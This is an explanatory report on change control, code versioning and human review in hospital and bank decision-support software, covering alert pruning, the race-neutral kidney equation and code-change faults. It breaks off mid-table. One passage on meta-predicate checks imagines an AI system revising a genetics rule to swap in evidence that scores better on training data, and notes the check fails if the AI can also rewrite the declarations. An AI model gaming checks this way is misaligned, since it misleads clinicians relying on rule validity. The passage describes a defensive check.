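# Change Control and Human Review in AI Decision Support for Healthcare and Finance

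## What is a decision-support system, and which parts of it change?

A decision-support system is software that gives a recommendation, score or alert to someone making a clinical or financial decision, or that acts within limits set by that person. Hospitals use these systems to warn about dangerous prescriptions and suggest diagnoses. Banks use them to score loan applications and check payments for fraud. The software has to be updated after it goes live because drug labels, coding schemes, lending policies and borrowers all change. Change control is the procedure for proposing, testing, approving, releasing and recording changes to the system, and for reversing them if needed. Some patients, applicants and payments are also unsuitable for automatic handling, so a person has to decide those cases individually.

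Suppose a hospital doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug, for a patient whose last blood test showed low potassium. Low potassium makes digoxin more toxic, so the hospital's software recommends correcting the potassium first or starting with a smaller dose. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, includes a low-potassium flag on digoxin orders among its examples. Or suppose a customer applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank's software checks that the applicant meets some basic conditions, scores how likely they are to repay, and compares the score with a cut-off. Applicants well above the cut-off get the loan, those well below it do not, and an employee looks at the ones in between.

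### Inside the hospital system

The digoxin alert starts from a rule, an explicit if-then instruction that people write. If the order is for digoxin and the latest potassium result is below a set level, the system warns the prescriber. *Logical Architecture* describes a common layout for systems that use such rules. It comes from SNOMED International, which maintains a large clinical vocabulary called SNOMED CT. The rules are stored in a knowledge base. When the doctor enters the order, a communications component passes it to an inference engine, which fetches the potassium result from the patient's record, looks up the relevant codes and checks whether the rule's conditions are met. If they are, the system sends a warning to the doctor's screen. New medical knowledge mostly changes the contents of the knowledge base, not the engine.

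A terminology is a maintained list of coded terms, such as RxNorm for drugs or LOINC for laboratory tests. Without one, programs can misinterpret each other's data. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) gives the example of a prescribing program that recommends "Metformin 500", meaning 500 milligrams of a diabetes drug, and another program that records the figure as micrograms, a thousandth of the dose. Under the paper's proposed shared coding, the system rejects the message if it lacks either metformin's RxNorm code or an explicit unit.

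Digoxin has several codes, for tablets, injections and different strengths. The rule therefore refers to a value set, the list of codes that it treats as meaning the same thing. An ontology is a terminology that also states formal relations between its terms, so that software can reason over them. SNOMED CT is an ontology. It links particular types of heart failure to the general term, so a rule about heart failure can apply to a patient whose record names only a particular type. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, uses SNOMED CT to help translate its business rules into decision-support rules, according to SNOMED International's *Clinical Decision Support*.

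Different parties usually own these parts. Outside bodies publish the terminologies. Clinical experts write the rules, or the hospital takes them from a specialist supplier; SNOMED International's *Knowledge Base* describes both arrangements. The hospital also controls the numerical thresholds at which rules fire, and can switch whole classes of alert on or off. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an older study of drug alerts in primary care, reports that Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, had about 5,000 active drug-interaction rules from commercial sources, which its own content committee reviewed and approved.

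These local choices can make a large difference. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) studied Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug rules, using a safety test. In the test, hospital staff enter fictitious patients and unsafe orders into their live system and record which orders trigger a warning. Medi-Span scored 94% with every alert switched on, before any hospital had installed it. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61.1% in 2017 and 68.8% in 2019, and individual hospitals ranged from 24.2% to 100% in 2018. For drugs that are risky in older patients, the product scored 100% and the average hospital scored 22%.

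Co and colleagues attribute the gap to local configuration. That is plausible, but they had the hospitals' test scores, not their settings. Their statistical model showed that the brand of record system accounted for almost none of the variation between hospitals, but it left more than 96% of that variation unexplained. Two of the five authors work for Medi-Span's supplier. A lower score can also reflect a deliberate choice, since hospitals turn alerts off partly to spare clinicians too many warnings. Still, a hospital may not be running the good rules it has bought.

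### Inside the bank system

The loan system also contains rules. Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), a guide from a British financial-inclusion organisation, has separate headings for deterministic rules, rules from data analysis, rules that use a credit score and rules based on expert judgement. A deterministic rule might refuse anyone under 18. The system has codes too, such as those for employment status or a missed payment.

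The score normally comes from a learned model, a program whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than set by written rules. Here the data are past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes a division of labour like the hospital's. A scoring company or the bank's own staff may build the model, but the bank sets the cut-off according to how much risk it is willing to take. Two banks can therefore buy the same model and lend to quite different people.

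Regulators treat these parts differently. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve published with two other US regulators, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition is broader than "learned model" because it would include a formula from economic theory. But it excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind them, so the guidance covers the credit score but not the age rule beside it. The regulators also excluded generative AI, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving, though they still expect a bank's general risk management to cover it. The guidance sets no enforceable standards.

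An organization that buys a model is still responsible for validating it. Validation means checking, before and during use, that a rule or model does what it is meant to do. The Federal Reserve describes validation of a purchased product, by the bank or an outside party, as an important element of managing its risk, even though the supplier may keep its code and data secret.

### Systems that contain a language model

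Newer systems add a language model, a learned model that produces text. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes one that drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function. The draft is plausible but may not reflect the hospital's own protocol or a recent dose adjustment. Such a system has at least three parts that can change separately: the model, the prompt (its standing instructions) and the documents it uses, such as the dosing protocol. The developer may replace the model while the hospital is rewriting the protocol.

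Proposals for dividing responsibility mostly agree. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* makes the physician responsible for the individual case, the institution for local validation and monitoring, and the developer for the model's design. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, vendors may supply model updates, but the institution authorises them, names a clinical owner and keeps its own record of the version in use. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* adds that each version change needs regression testing, which means rerunning old test cases to check whether anything has broken.

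Practice may be some way behind. In March 2026 Epic, a major US supplier of health records, announced Agent Factory, a tool that lets any staff member at a health system configure an AI agent without writing code. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites this announcement alongside a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders, in which only 29% reported enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI and tracing where it came from. If any staff member can create a component, it is harder to tell who owns it.

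### How a change gets into the system

A rule goes out of date when medicine or policy changes and nobody updates the rule. A learned model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because of drift, which is a change over time in the incoming data or in how the data relate to outcomes. For example, a credit model built on loans from years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once their repayments have risen. This kind of decline can be harder to see than a change in medicine or policy, and somebody has to notice it before the model can be corrected.

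Kang and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Tasmania, propose a single procedure for changing rules, ontologies, models and workflow logic. It has seven steps: propose, validate, simulate, approve, apply, anchor and monitor. In their example, new research links a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease in the body, to a rare autoimmune condition. A clinician formally proposes adding the biomarker to the hospital's knowledge base, connecting it to the condition and adjusting the diagnostic rule. A validation team then checks the connection and looks for conflicts with existing rules for interpreting laboratory results.

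The system then simulates the new rule on five years of past patient cases, and the team checks that the risk estimates are plausible and that false alarms have not increased. Authorised reviewers sign off, and the rule goes live as a new version of the rule set, with the old version still available. Anchoring fixes the new version as a reference point, so that an auditor can later establish which rules were in force on a given day. Monitoring tools then count how often the biomarker triggers the rule with real patients. If alerts spike unexpectedly, the system pauses the update and rolls back to an earlier approved version.

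The paper is a design proposal. Its hospital and biomarker are illustrations, and Kang and colleagues list empirical validation, through long-running case studies, as future work. The example also leaves out some difficulties. If the biomarker is newly identified, few patients from the past five years will have been tested for it, so the simulation may have little data to use. A bank has a related problem when it tests a lower cut-off on old applications, because it knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. Kang and colleagues also don't give a number for what counts as a spike, and a hospital would have to choose one before release for the rollback to work. The order of the steps still seems sound, especially testing on past cases before approval, so that the people who sign can see the results first.

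If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan for a medical device that contains AI, the maker can later change the device within the plan's limits without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

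### Approving a change and deciding a case

The reviewers who sign off the biomarker rule and the doctor who answers the digoxin alert do different jobs, although people often call both "human oversight". Kang and colleagues also describe the doctor's job. When their system marks a drug change as safety-critical, it holds the order until a clinician has reviewed the inputs, the reasoning and the laboratory values and approved the change in writing. If a drug's helpful and harmful doses are close together, as with digoxin, a second clinician must independently review the change and sign too.

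Escalation means sending a case from the system to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one, often because confidence in the system's output is low. An override is a person's decision to reject or change the system's recommendation. The doctor might override the digoxin warning because the patient has had potassium since the blood test. This affects only that patient's treatment and doesn't change the rule, so the next patient with low potassium will set off the same alert. At the bank, an employee who approves an applicant just under the cut-off makes one exception, whereas a committee that lowers the cut-off changes the result for everyone between the old and new cut-offs, including future applicants.

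The two jobs call for different evidence. The doctor needs this patient's results, and the committee needs figures on many borrowers. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* similarly notes that a hospital clinician signing a note and a coder assigning a diagnosis code judge by different standards, and it warns against covering such roles with a generic claim that a human is in the loop. A bank's committee could be careful while its loan officers are hurried, or the reverse.

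A mistake in the first job can also cause one in the second. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the FDA considers it stronger when the decision is urgent. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt appeared. Suppose that whoever last updated the digoxin value set left out the code for a new tablet. No alert appears for that tablet, and a doctor who relies on the alert may not check the potassium.

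A case that exposes a gap in the rules can also lead to a change in them. In another illustration by Kang and colleagues, a patient has a moderate fever, unusual chest discomfort, normal inflammatory markers and a rare combination of medicines. The learned model returns a low-confidence prediction, and the knowledge base contains nothing about how those medicines interact. The system passes the case to the clinician with the reasons for the uncertainty, and offers only a list of possible diagnoses and suggested next tests rather than force a diagnosis. It also logs the case for clinical experts, who later decide whether to add to the interaction rules.

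The clinician has to treat the patient that day and can't wait for the experts to reach a conclusion. The experts have reason to look for a missing rule, but a single odd case is a poor basis for writing one. If they draft an addition, it starts as a proposal at the first of the seven steps and needs the same test on past patients as the biomarker rule.

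## How does a hospital approve a change to a clinical rule?

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has thousands of interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups that clinicians must answer before continuing. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people there between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen were clinicians who receive the alerts, and the other seven help approve, design or maintain them.

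Suppose the hospital had no low-potassium warning for digoxin, and a doctor asked for one after a patient came to harm. The request would go to the information systems team, which builds and maintains alerts, and to a clinical lead, a practising clinician who reviews that hospital's requests and helps with the design. A specialty committee, probably the one for medication safety, would then decide.

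### From request to live alert

The committees are reluctant to add alerts because they think the hospital already has too many. One member told Khan and Schnipper that it would take a very large safety issue or a regulatory requirement to justify another. For digoxin, the medical evidence is easy to find, but it's harder to show that doctors at this hospital are missing low potassium results and that a pop-up is the best remedy. When a cardiology group asked for a pop-up about heart-monitoring orders, for example, colleagues suggested putting the guidance on the order form instead.

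Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville has published a ten-step procedure for reviewing alerts. In *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) tell reviewers to check clinical guidelines, quality measures and recent research, and to consult local experts. They also say the people who will receive the alert should have a say. For example, primary care doctors order most cancer screening, even though a breast surgeon may know the most about it.

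The Brigham has no single group in charge of improving its alerts. An information systems employee described taking a proposal to one committee, waiting a month for its next meeting, and then hearing that another committee should see it too. Checking the alerts on intravenous contrast, a dye used in scans, against a new hospital policy took months. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends one multidisciplinary committee for AI tools, with members from clinical leadership, informatics, safety, legal or compliance, and the relevant specialty. That might speed up approval, but the paper has no data on whether it does.

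Once a committee agrees, analysts build the alert in a development copy of the record system and test it on fictitious patients. The Brigham then runs it in silent mode, usually for a few weeks and sometimes a month. In this mode, the rule runs on live patient data and the software logs each firing, but clinicians don't see the warning. For the digoxin alert, the log would show how many warnings a day to expect. Staff could also read a sample of charts to check whether the patient's potassium was low and whether the doctor had already ordered a supplement.

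Silent testing can expose problems that a replay of old cases would miss. Nurses and doctors often enter observations some time after making them, so a completed record may contain facts that weren't there when the rule would have run. But a silent test can't show how doctors will react to the alert. It also reveals little about patients the alert missed, unless someone looks for them separately.

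The results help the hospital decide whether to switch the alert on. McCoy and colleagues advise releasing only one or a few changes at a time, keeping the old version in case of a rollback, and checking on the day of release that the change has reached the live system. Staff then monitor how often the alert fires and how often clinicians override it. A sudden drop in firings may mean that a code change has broken the rule.

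### Why old alerts stay

The Brigham's information systems team meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. It takes some back to the committees that approved them, which often resist. The hospital retires zero to two alerts a month. An employee admitted that the team had fallen behind on checking alerts after their first six months in use.

The committees have a reason to resist removing alerts. If they remove one and a patient is then harmed, the connection is obvious, and regulators may cite the hospital. The harm from keeping an alert is spread over thousands of small interruptions. These also affect safety, because clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that frequent false alarms had led them to dismiss most alerts, including useful ones. The study covers one hospital, and about 430 of the people invited did not reply, so the respondents may have had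 unusually strong opinions. Still, removing two alerts a month seems unlikely to make much difference to a stock of thousands.

People also disagree about what counts as a good alert. The Brigham employee considered 20% acceptance very good. David Bates, who researches drug alerts, told EHRIntelligence that an alert should change what the clinician does at least a third of the time, and ideally half. Acceptance is a convenient measure, but a rarely accepted alert could be worth keeping if it occasionally prevents a death. The rate also doesn't show whether clinicians were right to override an alert. To judge that, someone, often a pharmacist, has to review individual cases. Khan and Schnipper argue that hospitals should also measure patient outcomes and the effect on clinicians' work.

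### Vanderbilt's pruning programme

In 2020 Vanderbilt asked the people who receive its alerts to help prune them, in a programme called Clickbusters. Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted the alert in 1.5% of all firings and 9.1% of interruptive ones.

Organisers grouped the alerts by topic and scored each group for burden, with one point for each firing and ten more for each interruptive alert that a clinician overrode. Volunteers chose alerts from the resulting list and reviewed each one's logic, firing data and history, the comments from people who had overridden it, and the clinical evidence. They then had to ask whether the alert should exist before trying to improve it. Volunteers earned points for their work, with more for burdensome or complicated alerts, and the winner of each round got a trophy and a $250 gift card.

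According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), the programme's sponsors, rather than its volunteers, ruled on the proposed changes or sent them to the relevant clinical committee.

Over two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. McCoy and colleagues estimate that this removed 71,227 firings a week, after adjusting for changes in how often untouched alerts fired. They report a 15.43% reduction, which is the sum of the two rounds' percentages, but the reduction is 14.6% of the original weekly total.

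A single alert about chronic care management, which a primary care doctor had identified as unnecessary, accounted for 40,813 of those firings, or 57%. Volunteers changed or switched off 51 other alerts, which together reduced firings by about 30,400. So a hospital could get much of the benefit by starting with the few alerts that fire most often, but it shouldn't expect to find another like the chronic care alert every year.

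Some changes kept the information but removed the interruption. For example, one volunteer replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. McCoy and colleagues did not report whether any of the changes affected patients' health, so the programme is stronger evidence that a hospital can cut alerts than that it can do so safely.

Regular review continues alongside the programme. The paper says the informatics team reviews each alert once or twice a year, but the Vanderbilt University Medical Center article says at least once every two years.

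### Removing race from the kidney equation

Thousands of hospitals and laboratories share some rules, and no single committee can change them for everyone. One such rule was the equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. In 1999, researchers added an adjustment for Black patients. The Associated Press's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to studies with few Black participants and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine.

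A widely used later version, from 2009, kept an adjustment. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are:

- **2009:** eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black
- **2021:** eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the old equation gives 20.8 if he is Black and 17.9 if he isn't. The new one gives 19.1 in both cases. Researchers refitted the equation rather than just deleting the race multiplier, so results also changed for patients who aren't Black.

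The difference mattered because a US patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant only at an eGFR of 20 or below. Under the old equation, this man would have qualified if he were white but not if he were Black.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation, which hospitals could adopt when they chose. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, then banned the use of any eGFR formula with a race variable in transplant listing from 27 July 2022. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) notes that programmes could still choose among the formulas without one.

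Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. Among Black patients' new registrations, the share made before dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Both changes are in the intended direction, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the ban from those of a second policy, which corrected past waiting times and began less than six months after the ban.

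### Correcting the decisions already made

The ban did not help Black patients whom the old equation had already kept waiting. On 5 January 2023, the OPTN therefore ordered every kidney transplant programme to search its waiting list for these patients and apply to have their lost time restored. The deadline was 3 January 2024.

This took much more work than changing the equation. The OPTN gave each programme a file of its current Black candidates, according to the OPTN's *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. Staff then had to find proof for each one. A sample patient letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) describes this proof as an old laboratory report showing the creatinine and a race-adjusted eGFR above 20 that falls to 20 or below when recalculated with a race-neutral equation. Some of these reports were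 years old and belonged to other health systems.

By early July 2023, halfway through the correction period, the network had completed 6,103 corrections, but only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that they had finished, according to OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report*. By the deadline, the network had completed 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients, according to Howell's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024). The median gain in waiting time was 1.7 years and the largest was 21 years. Another 781 applications remained unprocessed, some because dates or laboratory values were missing. All 230 active programmes had by then confirmed that they had searched their lists and submitted every correction due.

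The corrections continued as new patients joined the list. The number of patients credited had reached 21,119 by June 2025, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), which summarises a study in JAMA Internal Medicine. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after January 2023 and found an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Rates then fell slowly, at the same pace as among other candidates, so the decline is not a sign that the benefit was wearing off.

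Moving some people up the waiting list could have delayed others, but the researchers found no significant change in the transplant rate for everyone else. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the ban on the old equation had come only months earlier, but the timing of the rise makes it likely that the credits helped.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports a similar figure, 32% of listings, from a separate analysis of the first year. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the JAMA Internal Medicine study, told the Associated Press that some patients may have had no kidney diagnosis until their organs failed, and that some transplant centres had more resources than others to search old records. The old equation could delay a diagnosis by making kidneys look healthier than they were, so some of the patients it harmed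 may have no early test result to prove it.

The programmes' confirmations were also weak evidence that every candidate had been properly checked. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, set out a proposal for programmes to write down their procedures, including which records staff would search, and to tell each candidate the result. The most disputed part required programmes to send these notices to everyone who had registered since 4 January 2024. Transplant staff said this would take resources from other work. The committee behind the proposal decided that patients' understanding of their own position mattered more, and gave programmes a year to send the notices. The board approved the rules in June 2025, and OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) gives 10 September 2025 as the effective date.

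If a hospital adds a missing tablet code to the digoxin value set, future patients will get the warning, but staff still have to find anyone now taking that tablet with low potassium. They can do so only if the hospital has kept the laboratory results and a record of which rule was in force. Some past decisions can't be corrected, such as when waiting-time credit comes too late for someone who died before January 2023.

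### Checking what evidence a rule uses

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic check that would run before a rule goes live. The rule's author declares constraints, called meta-predicates, on the kind of evidence the rule may use. The software compares these declarations with a dictionary that classifies each data item by purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method.

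The check is built into AnFiSA, an open-source program that searches the differences in a patient's DNA, called variants, for possible causes of rare disease. One rule discards any variant with a frequency above 1% in a population database, because a variant that common is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The rule's author declares that it uses population genetics and concerns an individual variant. The dictionary classifies the frequency the same way, so the rule passes.

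Another rule is labeled as using evidence from observed disease, also about an individual variant. But it tests pLI, a score that describes a whole gene and comes from population data. The software rejects the rule because of both mismatches and reports them.

The check could also catch a change that improves accuracy for a questionable reason. Bouzinier and colleagues imagine an AI system revising a rule that selects variants with clinical evidence of disease. The AI replaces that evidence with a computer prediction of damage, which scores better on the training data. The declarations still require clinical evidence, so the revised rule fails the check. The check works only if the AI can't rewrite the declarations too.

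A rule can pass the software's check and still be clinically wrong. If someone mistypes the 1% frequency limit as 10%, the kind of evidence stays the same, so the software doesn't flag the error. The dictionary can also contain mistakes. The paper lists population frequency under different methods in two of its tables, so a rule that declared a method could pass or fail depending on which entry the software used.

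The check requires only one data item to match each declaration, so a rule can pass even if its other items are of a different kind. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this because a stricter test would reject too many legitimate rules that mix types of evidence. But a transplant rule that declared laboratory evidence could test both eGFR and race, because eGFR alone would satisfy the declaration. They sketch constraints that would forbid particular items, such as race, but have not built them.

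Even those constraints might have missed the race adjustment in the old kidney equation. The adjustment was part of the eGFR calculation, so a transplant rule that used eGFR would have appeared to use only a laboratory value. The constraints could catch it only if the dictionary recorded the inputs to each calculated number.

The demonstration ran a set of rules from a Brigham genetics programme on 5.6 million variants. The rules selected 55, and the software could show which rule had selected or rejected any variant. Bouzinier and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and say that trials still need to compare error rates with and without the check. Their procedure follows the check with a test on variants whose correct classification is known, which could expose a limit of 10%.

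## What breaks when a medical or financial code changes, and how are versions recorded?

A rule that a hospital has approved and tested can stop working, even if nobody edits it, when a code it looks for changes. The people who change the code may work in another department or for an outside body and may not know the rule exists.

### How a terminology changes

A clinician who wants a new term in SNOMED CT normally applies through a national release centre, which manages the vocabulary in one country. According to SNOMED International's *Change requests*, the centre should pass on only requests of international relevance. SNOMED International's staff then decide whether to make the change, and they give a reason if they decline.

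SNOMED International publishes a new edition of SNOMED CT every month, but users decide how often to update, according to its *Do I have to consume SNOMED CT on a monthly basis?*. So two hospitals can be running different editions on the same day.

Editors mark an old code inactive and keep distributing it instead of deleting it, so that old records stay readable. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* requires them to choose a reason, which determines how the old code can point to a replacement. A duplicate points to exactly one surviving code. An ambiguous code points to one or more codes it might have meant, and some outdated codes point to nothing.

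Software can safely replace a duplicate code with the one that was kept. If a code is ambiguous, someone has to decide which meaning applies in the rule, and an old patient record may not show which one the doctor meant. If a code has no replacement, a hospital may have to rewrite the rule. For example, in its *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), SNOMED International retired eleven codes for patients awaiting a procedure because it considered them administrative, and it named no replacements. The same edition raised the maximum length of a description from 255 to 4,096 characters, which could break software with a fixed limit even if no codes changed.

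The National Library of Medicine builds RxNorm, the US drug terminology, from other organisations' drug lists. Its staff put names that mean the same thing, such as five ways of writing "naproxen 250 mg tablet", under one code. The Library publishes a full release on the first Monday of each month, or on Tuesday if Monday is a federal holiday, with weekly updates in between. The last full release of 2026 is due on 7 December.

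The National Library of Medicine never reuses the codes for its standard drug names, but it sometimes merges, splits or archives them, according to its *RxNorm Overview*. A replacement code can also become obsolete, so software may have to follow more than one replacement to reach a current code.

Splitting a code can leave a value set incomplete. Fiasp and NovoLog are brands of the same insulin, but Fiasp acts faster. They used to share three generic codes, for the cartridge, the pen and the solution. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *RxNorm February 2026 Monthly Release* (2026) lists three new generic codes for Fiasp, while NovoLog keeps the old ones. A value set containing only the old generic codes would miss a prescription recorded under a new one.

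Banks face the same problem with ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages. Banks and other users submit change requests, which groups of industry experts review in a yearly cycle. Each message's name includes its version, so the "08" at the end of "pacs.008.001.08", a customer credit transfer, means version 8. Some code lists, such as those for the purpose of a payment, are kept outside the message definitions and change quarterly. If a bank's rule holds payments with certain purpose codes, it won't hold payments with a new code until someone adds that code to the rule.

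### The amiodarone alert

Software at Brigham and Women's Hospital suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Amiodarone is a heart-rhythm drug that commonly causes an underactive thyroid. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces how this alert failed.

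In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule, which still checked for 40. At first this made no difference. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients got code 7099, but the rule wouldn't have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year.

New patients began reaching a year on amiodarone in November 2010, and no alert appeared for them. The total number of alerts fell only gradually, as earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. In February 2013, Adam Wright chose this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system for another study, and it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next day by making it accept either code.

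The alert fired 23,519 times during the fault. Wright and colleagues fitted a trend to the periods before and after, allowing for weekends, and estimated that it would have fired 33,293 times without the fault. About 9,774 alerts, or 29% of the expected total, never appeared. The same patient can trigger the alert repeatedly, so the number of patients affected was probably smaller. The paper doesn't report whether any of them had undetected thyroid disease.

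The Library's policy on reusing RxNorm codes would not have helped, because 40 and 7099 were the record system's own codes. An alarm for sudden drops in firing might also have missed the fault, because the decline was slow. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it, and rerunning tests on existing rules after any related change.

Another fault at the Brigham caused too many alerts. One rule suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one, and it relied on a separate service to identify those drugs. After a server restart, the service began reporting that no drugs belonged to the group, so the alert also fired for patients who were already taking aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, instead of the expected 24,751.

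Users reported that fault almost immediately. They had no reason to report a thyroid alert they never saw, which helps explain why its failure lasted more than three years. In the paper's survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 24 had learned of faults from users and only six from reviewing reports on their alerts. Eighteen said changes to codes or data fields had contributed to faults. The sample wasn't representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) also found that code updates were a recurring cause across organisations and record systems.

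### Value sets that include too much

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving a drug's route, meaning how it enters the body. Three hid alerts that should have appeared, four produced false alerts, and two affected tools that select patients.

| Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Missing alert | Varenicline nasal spray, for dry eyes, counted as a stop-smoking drug, so smokers using it got no prompt for treatment |
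| Missing alert | Timolol eye drops counted as a beta-blocker for the heart, so some heart patients got no prompt for one |
| Missing alert | The software ignored duplicates given by different routes, so it missed patients on both oral and injected anticoagulants |
| False alert | Cyclosporine eye drops triggered advice to monitor drug levels |
| False alert | Steroid creams or eye drops triggered a duplicate warning when a doctor prescribed a steroid that acts on the whole body |
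| False alert | Antibiotic eye drops triggered a heart-rhythm warning meant for other forms of the drug |
| False alert | Lidocaine applied to the skin triggered a warning about a second anaesthetic |
| Wrong patients | Minoxidil for hair loss counted as a blood-pressure drug in a tool for recruiting trial participants |
| Wrong patients | Steroid injections into joints counted as long-term steroid use in a tool for prioritising COVID-19 vaccination |

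Varenicline had been available as a stop-smoking tablet since 2006, and a hospital built its value set for the drug by listing ingredients. The fault began when the FDA approved a nasal spray in 2021 and the software automatically added it to the value set because it had the same ingredient. One of the researchers noticed the problem only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

If a hospital lists individual products instead, it may miss a new digoxin tablet. Listing by ingredient includes the tablet but may also include an unrelated spray or cream. Wright and colleagues suggest considering a route limit even for drugs that currently have only one route, and notifying staff whenever a new route appears. But limiting every rule by route would be a mistake. In the anticoagulant case, the software missed a dangerous combination because it took route into account.

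### QRISK2 in English general practice

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The software company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. QRISK2 used Read 2 clinical codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so TPP had to map one set to the other. The calculator lacked some clinical codes and the mapping contained errors, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

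The problem arose when the calculator took data automatically from the patient's record. Scores were unaffected if doctors cleared the calculator and entered everything by hand. TPP found the errors in April 2016, disabled the calculator in May and had it working again in June, but scores dating back to 2009 could have been wrong.

TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. This looks like a rough estimate. Geddes wrote in NHS England's letter to practices (*In full*) that an average practice might need to review "up to around 100" patients. MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to these patients low.

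A small error mattered most near a treatment threshold. The national guideline recommended offering statins at a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014 and at 10% after that. Practices therefore prioritized patients who weren't taking statins and whose risk had appeared below a threshold but was now above it.

Fixing the calculator did not show what each old score should have been, because the new scores used current data. Part of any difference could reflect the patient's age or a new illness. For patients already taking statins, the new score used a cholesterol reading that the drug had lowered. If that score was now below 10%, the doctor couldn't tell whether the patient had ever needed the drug. NHS England suggested explaining this and letting the patient choose whether to continue or try stopping, with annual checks.

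NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) allowed practices to claim £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP, and set a deadline of 31 October 2017 for starting any treatment needed. Reviewing 270,000 patients at that rate would cost about £1.75 million.

### What to record about a decision

Suppose a doctor ordered digoxin in June 2026 for a patient with low potassium, and the hospital wants to know in December why the order went ahead. In this hospital, a rule triggers the warning and a language model drafts the advice that appears with it. An invented record might contain:

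| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Digoxin order, 4 June 2026, 10:42 |
| Input | Patient and drug codes as received; potassium 3.1 mmol/L, sampled at 06:15 and available at 07:50 |
| Rule | Digoxin and low potassium, version 7, live since 12 March 2026 |
| Threshold | Potassium below 3.5 mmol/L, version 2 |
| Value set | Digoxin products, version 14 |
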